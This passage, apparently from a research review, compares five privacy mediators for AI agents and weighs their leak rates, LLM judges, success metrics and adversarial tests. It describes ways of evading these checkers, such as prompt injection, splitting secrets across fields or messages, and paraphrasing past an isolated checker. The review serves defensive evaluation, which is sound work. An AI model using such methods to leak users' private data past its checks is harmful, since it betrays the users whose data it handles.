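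Their main comparison also used simulated agents that filled in every optional field. Before rewriting, the average privacy cost was 11.68, almost three times the 4.10 measured with live models. They reply that the costs after rewriting were similar, at 0.59 and 0.46, and that a statistical test showed equivalence within a margin of 1.0, which is larger than either cost. At a margin of 0.25, the test no longer showed equivalence.

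Yang and colleagues had people relabel all 600 of their test requests. The new labels raised GuardianAgentFlow's success rate from 91.4% to 96.5% and the single model call's from 83.2% to 88.5%. The gap between them hardly changed. GuardianAgentFlow also scored 99.3% on 278 new requests with different wording and private details. But those requests came from templates by the same team and involved the same 30 websites, and even simple pattern rules did better on them than on the first set.

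### Judges, success and older models

Most of the leak rates come from language models' judgments. Yang and colleagues compared their PrivacyLens judge, a small Mistral model, with two human reviewers. The reviewers agreed with each other about disclosure in 100 of 102 sent messages. The judge agreed with each reviewer in 52 of 60 PrivacyLens cases. An error rate of about 13% is large when two mediators' leak rates differ by two percentage points, although errors that affect both equally would partly cancel out.

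Changing the judge also changed the results. With a larger Llama model as the judge, GuardianAgentFlow's leak rate was 22.3% in the first run, against an average of 16.6% with the Mistral judge. GuardianAgentFlow still did better than the single model call, but the two tied when each was combined with PrivacyChecker, with 56.1% of actions both helpful and free of leaks. With the Mistral judge, GuardianAgentFlow and PrivacyChecker together had led by 2.6 points.

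The results in the FlowSeal paper depend less on the judge. In one attack, FlowSeal's leak rate was 0.5% with the main judge and 0.8% and 1.0% with two others. The rate for the defense it was replacing stayed above 50% with all three. A difference that large is unlikely to come from the judge. FlowSeal's exact rate is less certain, because all three judges are language models and may miss the same paraphrased leaks.

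Measures of task success are even weaker. ToolMinimize's 100% measures only whether arguments are valid, a limit that Li and Xu acknowledge and tried to address with their 20 tasks on simulated tools. Yang and colleagues check whether required phrases remain in the message, which they describe as a stand-in for preserving the task. PrivacyLens has a model rate one proposed action. None of these measures establishes that a real recipient could act on what it received.

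Several results also come from older models. Li and Xu's live test used GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Llama-3.3-70B, and Wang and colleagues' models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer agents tend to over-share less, so a mediator has less to remove. They may also follow a checking prompt more reliably. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B leaked in 11.8% of cases with reasoning on and 15.9% with it off. But newer models are also better at inferring secrets from what remains in a message, as OCELOT's own tests showed. The older figures could therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic for newer models.

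The FlowSeal paper reports tests with three different agent models, all from 2025. Leakage under one attack stayed between 0.5% and 1.9%. This consistency makes sense because FlowSeal's code calls the checker no matter what the agent decides. In most versions of PrivacyChecker, the agent's own model makes the judgments, so results with one model are a poor guide to results with another.

### Who has tried to break them?

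A mediator can score far better against a standard set of attacks than against someone who knows how it works. Xie and Li did the most to address this. For each rulebook, a team spent at least 20 hours looking for messages that would satisfy the rules and still leak, then patched the gaps it found. Separately, Xie and Li generated 1,000 attacks of each of three types per rulebook. They committed in advance to withdrawing their claim about labelling errors if more than 5% got through. They reported that 1.7% did. But they wrote many of the attack templates themselves, and an outsider might think of methods they didn't.

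GuardianAgentFlow and the single model call both resisted all 180 injected instructions, so the attacks were too easy to reveal any difference between them. Li and Xu tried ten ways of disguising private data. After they added a decoder, ToolMinimize detected nine but still missed values split across several fields. The FlowSeal paper mentions a similar weakness, in which an attacker spreads one fact over several harmless-looking messages, but doesn't test it. OCELOT's attack set did include secrets split within a message.

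The three disguised attacks in the FlowSeal paper target consent prompts rather than FlowSeal itself, which partly explains its low leak rates against them. An attacker who knew about FlowSeal would focus on its isolated checker, perhaps by paraphrasing.

PrivacyChecker is the only one of the five mediators that another team attacked in these papers, and almost half of those runs leaked. One case isn't enough to predict how the others would do, but it is a reason to treat leak rates from a developer's own tests as provisional, especially for a mediator that relies on a model to judge text an attacker can influence.

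The five papers include no independent test of OCELOT, ToolMinimize, FlowSeal or GuardianAgentFlow, and none repeats another team's main experiment under the original conditions. Yang and colleagues' adaptation of PrivacyChecker comes closest to a replication. Other researchers could start from the code published by Yang and colleagues and the benchmarks published by Li and Xu and by Xie and Li. In the most informative next test, several mediators would process the same drafts from the same current agent, people would check the results, and a separate team would attack each mediator.
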